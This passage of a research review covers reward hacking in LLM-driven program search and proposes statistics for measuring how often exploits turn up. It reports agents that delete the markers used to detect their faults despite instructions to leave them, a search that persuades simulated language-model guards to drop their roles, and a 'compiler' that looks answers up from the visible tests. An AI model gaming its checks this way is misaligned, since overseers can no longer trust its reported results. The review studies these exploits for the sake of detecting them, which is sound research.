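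Other mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had similar trouble. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) mentions apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a faulty scoring system. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that the search tends to stall or exploit loopholes unless the score rises smoothly as solutions get closer to the goal. If partial progress on the real task doesn't raise the score, exploiting a loophole may be the only way to raise it.

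One of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments produced an exploit that random mutation could hardly have found. The evaluator used cheap language models to play the guards in a logic puzzle. Each evolved program questioned the guards and then opened one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. The search soon found a strategy that would always win $110 against perfect guards, but it averaged only $83 because the models misread its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's notes then included a proposal to attack the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules. Later programs averaged $110 by persuading the guards to abandon their roles and tell the truth, a strategy that would have failed against guards who kept to their roles.

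The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. An agent edits a copy of its own code, and the search keeps every working version as a possible parent. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this system to try to fix a fault in which the model sometimes wrote out a tool's results without having run the tool. The agent's code added a marker to the record whenever it ran a tool. If the model's own text contained these markers, the evaluator counted the result as invented.

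The best agent that did not game the evaluation scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored a perfect 2 by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. It still had the fault, but the evaluator could no longer detect it. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agents could see the code.

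Other exploits look like ordinary programming mistakes. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the early winners that discarded nothing had sorted the stored items by importance but left out the final step of cutting the list to the permitted length. Such a mistake requires no insight into the evaluator, because selection keeps it if it raises the score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that gaming is no longer just a set of isolated bugs, because models can now reason about how they are being evaluated. The logic puzzle supports this view, but the missing step is the kind of bug that older searches exploited.

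### An audit of 600 runs

In their token study of October 2026, Oved and colleagues counted how often a search run's best program was an exploit that hadn't done the task. They had records of 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks. Each run lasted 200 iterations, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote the candidate programs.

| Task | Worst fault | Runs whose best program was faulty |
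|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | Scheduled 3 of 300 | 3 of 120 |
| PRISM, which schedules requests to a language model | Answered 2 per cent of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Cloudcast, which plans data transfers | Sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Misreported its price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles into a square | None | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem, which spreads points out in a triangle | None | 0 of 120 |

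The winner share ranged from zero to 18 per cent, although the model, methods and number of iterations were the same. The most likely reason is that the evaluators differed. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks checked the whole output and rejected, for example, any answer with a point outside the triangle.

The PRISM records included the number of requests each program had answered, so the researchers could exclude the faulty programs before comparing methods. Without this check, the highest-scoring program from 40 runs would have been faulty under all three methods.

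The researchers found most of the other faults only by re-running the programs. They went through each run in order and checked a program only if its score beat the best score verified so far, so they re-ran about six programs per run instead of 200. They had to drop three transaction runs entirely, rather than just discard the winning program, because exploits occupied the whole upper part of the runs' archives, as in the run whose 69 best programs were all the same exploit.

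The transaction exploit changed the study's main comparison, which was between evolution and independent sampling, where the model writes each program afresh from the task description. With the same number of tokens, AdaEvolve's best score appeared to be 5.06 times that of independent sampling. Counting only complete schedules reduced the ratio to 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04 because none of its 40 winners had left out a transaction.

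The original ratio also implies that the independently written programs scored no more than about 4,200, far below the exploit's 21,277. There were 8,000 of these programs, as many as the candidates in AdaEvolve's 40 runs, yet apparently none used the extreme exploit. Repeated editing seems to have found high-scoring exploits that writing programs independently did not, though in only 3 of the 120 runs.

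The researchers repeated the transaction experiment with another model, gemini-2.5-flash, and all 118 winners they checked scheduled every transaction. The exploit may depend on the model, but the difference could also be luck. If the three exploits had been equally likely to occur in any of the 238 runs, all three would have occurred in gpt-5-mini's runs about 13 per cent of the time. Gemini-2.5-flash also produced gaming, as three of its Cloudcast winners misreported their price.

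### Visible tests and hidden tests

SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, covers much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent writes a program, runs the visible tests and improves it over many steps, while a search method decides which version to continue from. One of the three methods, AIDE, resembles evolution because it branches from the highest-scoring version. SpecBench measures the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

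The clearest exploit came from an agent that had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, AIDE had found a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones, but it abandoned that program for the table.

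Zhao and colleagues say such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results could not recognise columns added by its code for joining tables.

A serious objection is that an agent may fail a hidden test because it was unable to do the task, not because it gamed the visible tests. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests, so the gap is close to 100 per cent minus the hidden score. An agent that writes worse programs will therefore have a larger gap, whether or not it has exploited anything. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but this could simply be because they are better programmers.

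Zhao and colleagues checked part of this objection by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. This should shrink the gap if an agent could have built a working program but had no incentive to. The gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task. It rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, which suggests that the agents on those tasks lacked the ability.

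Another compiler supports the objection more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different set of tests, so it could not have gamed SpecBench's visible ones. It still passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and only 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs, which the tests used in its development did not include. SpecBench's gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests exaggerate a program's quality, but not a count of exploits.

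The same caution applies to the effect of program size. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). Larger programs have more combinations of features for the visible tests to miss, but they are also harder to write.

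### Filters for exploits

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used a score cutoff to filter out exploits on the Cloudcast task. Their score was 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. When they read the programs, they found that genuine ones scored at most about 0.01, while programs that exploited the evaluator typically scored above 0.015, so they discarded every score above 0.015.

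A score of 0.01 corresponds to a cost of $99, and 0.015 to about $66. The filter would therefore reject a genuine plan that cut the best cost by more than a third, and accept any exploit with a smaller effect. The false price in Oved and colleagues' audit improved the best result by only about 3 per cent, so the filter would probably have missed it.

A limit on the score is more reliable when it can be proved mathematically. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tested Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. The best valid solutions score about 2.636. Without a filter, agents using gpt-5.2-codex produced programs with scores above ten billion.

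Vesper's filter, a second agent that reads each candidate's code, flagged 7.8 per cent of this model's candidates as exploits, and 16.6 per cent when the agents could look up earlier attempts. The filter flagged none of the 376 candidates from the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini. That model produced far fewer candidates, which alone probably does not explain the difference. At a rate of 7.8 per cent, about 29 of them would have been exploits, and the model's best scores were plausible even without the filter. But there were only two runs in each setting, all on one task, and candidates in the same run are related.

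The paper's results do not support its conclusion that the filter also helped the stronger model find better solutions. Without the filter, the best score was 2.63599 in both settings after the researchers discarded totals above 3. With the filter, it was 2.63599 in one setting and 2.63110 in the other.

Vesper and SpecBench measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps, compared the quality of finished programs, which should improve as models get better at programming. Vesper counted suspected exploits among all the candidates, including those that would never have won. A stronger model could write better programs on average and also find more ways to cheat.

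Agents can also be asked to check their own work for gaming. In an earlier study appended to the SpecBench paper, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 100 steps to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that perform a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole network with it. They counted a result as gaming if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. When agents reviewed their work after an improvement in the visible score, the gaming rate fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent. On ten algorithm-design problems, the same kind of review raised the rate from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

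### Whether gaming grew with the search budget

The kernel study gives the most direct evidence that the gap between visible and hidden success rates grows with more search. The gap rose from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The agents, tasks and scoring method stayed the same, so the extra steps made the visible score a worse guide to real performance.

Some of this growth may not come from exploits. If a kernel accounts for 1 per cent of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5 per cent faster, a gain that ordinary variation in timing could hide. The study would then count a real improvement as gaming. A task also counts as gamed only after the agent has improved its visible score, and more agents will have done so by step 100 than by step 10. The share of visible improvements that were false at each step would be more informative.

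SpecBench's results over time are more mixed. The typical gap never disappeared. For the agents Codex and Claude Code, it began fairly small and rose in later steps, but it stayed flatter under a search method that kept only the best version so far. The gap at the 90th percentile stayed large throughout and often grew. Here too, some growth would occur without any new exploits, because a program that passes 30 per cent of the visible tests can't have a gap of more than 30 points, and that limit rises with the visible score.

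In Oved and colleagues' audit, AdaEvolve found the transaction exploit so early and with so little compute that extra search did not make it more severe. The ratio was 5.06 whether the researchers matched the number of candidates or the number of tokens. The comparison with gemini-2.5-flash used almost the same number of runs and iterations, so any real difference there came from the model rather than the amount of search.

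Other exploits turned up late. The agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine was number 114 in a run of 150 iterations, so the search had apparently produced more than 100 other agents first, even though this one was only two modifications away from the original. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped after 100 iterations, the agent that scored 1.67 without cheating would probably have had the highest score. In the study of working memory, the program that changed supposedly locked code appeared only at iteration 1,264. Each example comes from a single run, so neither shows how often a longer search would find such an exploit.

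## How to measure exploit discovery against search budget

To measure how often a longer search finds an exploit, researchers would need many runs against one unchanged evaluator. Much of the method already exists in fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs, because fuzzing researchers also search for faults that nobody can list in advance. Such experiments are easy to get wrong, and in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) found problems in the experimental evaluations of all 32 fuzzing papers they surveyed.

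### What to fix and what to record

The evaluator has to stay the same in every run. Experimenters normally repair a loophole as soon as they notice it, but comparing runs from before and after a repair would mix the effect of the repair with the effect of the search budget.

The experimenter also needs a check of real performance that doesn't share the evaluator's faults. Stroebl and colleagues used a larger set of tests to find errors that the smaller set, used to select the programs, had missed. The larger set had faults too. On 28 tasks, it rejected every program that had passed the smaller set, whichever model had written it, mainly because the code that compared answers failed on large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped those tasks so that correct programs wouldn't be counted as wrong.

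Experimenters should write down the rule for calling something an exploit before the runs begin, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. Fuchs and colleagues note that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them, but a rule about outcomes avoids much of this difficulty. For example, "the schedule leaves out a transaction" covers tricks that a list of forbidden tricks would miss because nobody had thought of them. The rule should also require an undeserved score of some stated size, so that programs that fail the check and score badly don't count as exploits.

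Finally, the software should log every candidate, with its parents, score, compute used and result on the independent check. If it logs only the winners, researchers can't tell when an exploit first appeared or whether a genuine solution later overtook it. Oved and colleagues say that storing one number per candidate would have saved them from rerunning programs.

### Varying one part of the budget at a time

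The walking-robot search used 50 controllers, 100 generations and 20 runs. An experimenter could multiply its budget by ten with 500 controllers, 1,000 generations or 200 runs. These changes affect a search differently, and an experimenter who made all three together could not tell which had mattered. It makes sense to change one at a time, then compare different ways of dividing the same total budget.

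The unit of budget also matters, whether it is candidates, tokens or time. The number of candidates measures how many chances the search had to hit a loophole, the number of tokens measures how much computation those chances took, and time depends on the hardware. When Oved and colleagues used gemini-2.5-flash on PRISM, the request-scheduling task, each candidate took about 65,400 tokens under AdaEvolve and 16,800 under OpenEvolve. Comparing them at equal numbers of candidates would have given AdaEvolve 3.9 times the computation. Prompts also grow during a run, so doubling the number of iterations more than doubles the tokens. Logging all three units lets readers compare searches by any of them.

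### How many runs it takes

Exploits that win only a few per cent of runs are hard to measure. Oved and colleagues audited the winners of 120 transaction-scheduling runs and found three exploits, or 2.5 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.5 to 7 per cent, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 200 to one in 14.

Comparing two budgets is harder still. For a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the number of runs needed at each budget is roughly:

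n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two winner shares.

| Winner share at the smaller budget | Winner share at the larger budget | Runs needed at each budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5% | 900 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 20% | 40% | 80 |

With 120 runs at each budget, an experimenter would have only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the exploit discovery rate from 2.5 to 5 per cent. If a study of that size found no significant difference, the result would provide almost no evidence about whether the budget mattered.

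Good logs reduce the computation needed for the comparison, because the first 200 iterations of an 800-iteration run are themselves a 200-iteration run. The experimenter can count the runs whose winner changes from genuine to exploit, or the reverse, between iterations 200 and 800. If the share of runs won by an exploit rises from 2.5 to 5 per cent and no run changes back, about 320 long runs are enough to detect the increase. This doesn't work for a search whose settings depend on its total length, such as one that shrinks its population to zero by the end.

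Many researchers skip this kind of calculation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Runs that never find an exploit

Recording the time to the first exploit gives more information than recording only whether each run found one. Some runs end without an exploit, and leaving them out would make exploits seem to arrive sooner than they do. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They call such cases censored and count each patient as at risk until the last day of observation.

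Suppose an experimenter plans ten runs of 10,000 candidates each. Three runs find an exploit, after 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 candidates. One run stops at 2,000 because a computer fails, two stop at 5,000 because of a power cut, and four finish without an exploit. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the chances of getting past each discovery:

| Candidates scored | Runs still going without an exploit | Chance of getting past this point | Estimated share of runs with no exploit so far |
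|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 8,000 | 5 | 4/5 | 63% |

The estimated discovery probability at 10,000 candidates is therefore 37 per cent. Dividing the three discoveries by the ten runs would give 30 per cent, because it counts the interrupted runs as if they had finished without finding an exploit.

If every candidate has the same chance of being a run's first exploit, the logarithm of the share of runs that haven't found one falls in a straight line as more candidates are evaluated. A steepening curve suggests that populations are evolving towards an exploit, and a flattening curve suggests that some runs are stuck where they can't reach one.

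The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to its chance of finding an exploit. A power cut satisfies this assumption, but it fails if an experimenter stops a run because the results look odd. Runs that stop at the first perfect score also need separate treatment, because a genuine solution can end the search before an exploit appears.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A study may also need to estimate how many exploits the search has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects in a forest and estimate how many species they haven't caught. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied ecologists' methods to fuzzing, treating each test input as a trapped insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

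The methods rely on rare species, since common ones are certain to turn up and reveal little about what is missing. Let n be the number of samples, f₁ the number of species seen exactly once, and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the chance that the next sample is a new species. Anne Chao's estimate gives the number of species still unseen:

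chance of a new species = f₁ / n

number unseen = [(n − 1) / n] × f₁² / (2f₂)

The natural sample for counting exploits is a whole run, because candidates within a run descend from one another. Suppose that 43 of 100 runs end in a genuine solution and the other 57 end in one of six exploits, which account for 40, 12, 2, 1, 1 and 1 runs. Three exploits appear once and one appears twice, so the next run has about a 3 per cent chance of ending in a new exploit, and between four and five exploits remain unseen.

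Böhme illustrated the estimates with a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. The fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), searched for inputs that made the program take new paths through its code.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
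| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | 6,370 | about 5,200 |

None of these inputs crashed the program. A crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is no higher than the chance that it produces a new species. The same reasoning works for exploits if the experimenter sorts all the winners, including genuine solutions, into kinds. If 1,000 runs produce no exploit but five kinds of genuine solution appear only once, the next run has at most about a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in an exploit.

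The estimates of the total were less reliable. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the total estimated after one day. Chao designed the estimate as a lower limit, and it can be far too low when some species (here, paths) are much rarer than others.

Like evolution, AFL also departs from the method's assumptions, because it keeps inputs that reach new code and changes them at random, so one discovery makes similar ones more likely. In some runs the number of paths seemed to level off and then jumped hours later. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs, with ten runs each. The estimated total came within 10 per cent of the true value in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. After one minute, the average error ranged from a 90 per cent underestimate to a 620 per cent overestimate.

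### Two strategies from 20 runs

The hockey study shows that these estimates can be badly wrong. Of the 20 independent agents, nine found one strategy and 11 found another. Because neither strategy appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new one is zero, and so is Chao's estimate of the number of unseen strategies. But the more diverse search found eight more.

The estimates were reasonable predictions of what more runs of the same kind would find. They describe one search method applied to an evaluator, not the evaluator itself. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers, comparing their limits to those of a net that can't catch anything smaller than its mesh. An experimenter who has stopped finding exploits with one method should try a different one before concluding that few are left.

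### The rising cost of new discoveries

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the number of faults found grows with the amount of search. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. LibFuzzer ran for six hours on each of 263 programs, with four repetitions, and on 25 programs with known security faults, with 20 repetitions. AFL ran on six programs for at least 96 hours, with ten repetitions.

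Each doubling of the number of machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional faults. A straight line fitted to new faults against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for at least 97 per cent of the variation. Doubling the machines did, however, halve the time needed to find the same faults. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to find the known faults fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute.

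Böhme and Falk simulated multiple machines by dividing recorded times by the number of machines, so a six-hour run on one machine stood for a 45-minute run on eight. The second result therefore follows directly from the calculation. The first is a real finding about longer runs, but it applies to many machines only if they share every discovery immediately. In a preliminary test, 32 copies of a fuzzer that didn't share discoveries did little better than 32 that tried inputs blindly, which is further evidence that independent runs can't substitute for longer ones.

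Böhme and Falk explain the pattern by the spread of probabilities. Suppose an evaluator has exploits that occur once in 1,000 candidates, once in 10,000, once in 100,000 and so on:

| Independent candidates | Expected number of different exploits found | Chance of finding the one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 63% |

Each tenfold increase in search budget adds about one exploit to the number found, while the chance of finding a particular rare exploit at first rises almost tenfold. A study should therefore increase its budget by a constant factor, for example from 100 to 400 to 1,600 candidates, and report both the number of distinct exploits found and the chance of finding a particular rare one.

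A seven-day experiment cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) also found roughly logarithmic growth, though in the amount of code reached, not in faults. The pattern would not hold if all the faults were equally likely, or if there were only one. The program libxml2 was also an exception, since AFL's discoveries there sped up again when Böhme and Falk extended the runs to three months.

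### Resampling with imperfect tests

Pooling results from different tasks can create a trend that no single task has. Stroebl and colleagues modelled a program that keeps asking a language model for answers until one passes the tests. They took their figures from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the programming benchmark HumanEval. It wrote a correct program 87 per cent of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58 per cent of the total, and 13 per cent of the time on hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply:

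| Attempt | Tasks that end with a correct program | Tasks that end with a wrong program | Share of passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| Second | 8% | 6% | 42% |
| Third | 3% | 4% | 58% |

With unlimited attempts, 72 per cent of tasks end with a correct program and 28 per cent with a wrong one. More computation can't improve on this, because the search stops at the first program that passes. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit is two attempts per task.

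On a hard task, though, the share of passing programs that are wrong is 63 per cent at every attempt. The share rises in the table only because the easy tasks drop out. Researchers who pooled several evaluators could mistake this rise for evidence that longer searches game the tests more, so they should report each evaluator separately. In the actual data, wrong programs became much more common with further attempts for some models and only slightly more common for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

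### An experiment on one evaluator

PRISM would be a good evaluator for a first experiment. In Oved and colleagues' audit, 22 of the 120 winners were faulty, a rate of 18 per cent with an interval of about 12 to 26, so it needs far fewer runs than transaction scheduling. Its logs already record how many requests each program answered. OpenEvolve's candidates for it cost only about 16,000 tokens each with gpt-5-mini. The experiment could go as follows:

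1. Freeze the evaluator, including its known loophole, and use one version of the language model throughout.
2. Write a second scoring program that counts every unanswered request as a failure. Call a candidate an exploit if its original score is more than 10 per cent above its corrected one, and use that difference as its severity.
3. Run OpenEvolve 200 times for 800 iterations each, with its usual population of 40. Record the results at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 iterations.
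4. Run it another 200 times with a population of 10 and 200 times with a population of 160, for 200 iterations each.
5. Have the model write 160,000 programs independently from the task description, to separate the effect of evolution from the number of candidates.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which budget each candidate came from inspect a random sample, to check the second scoring program.

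This would use at least 4.6 billion tokens, compared with about 2.9 billion for the 600 runs in the audit. The experimenter can calculate the effect of adding runs without further searches by drawing groups of runs from the records.

A survival curve would show how the probability of discovering an exploit changes with the length of a run, and the winners at each length would show the exploits' share of the winners and their severity. If the winner changed from a genuine solution to an exploit in 15 per cent of runs between 200 and 800 iterations, and the other way in 5 per cent, the experiment would have almost a 90 per cent chance of detecting the change. If discovery rose while the exploits' share of the winners fell, that would mean genuine solutions were overtaking the exploits.
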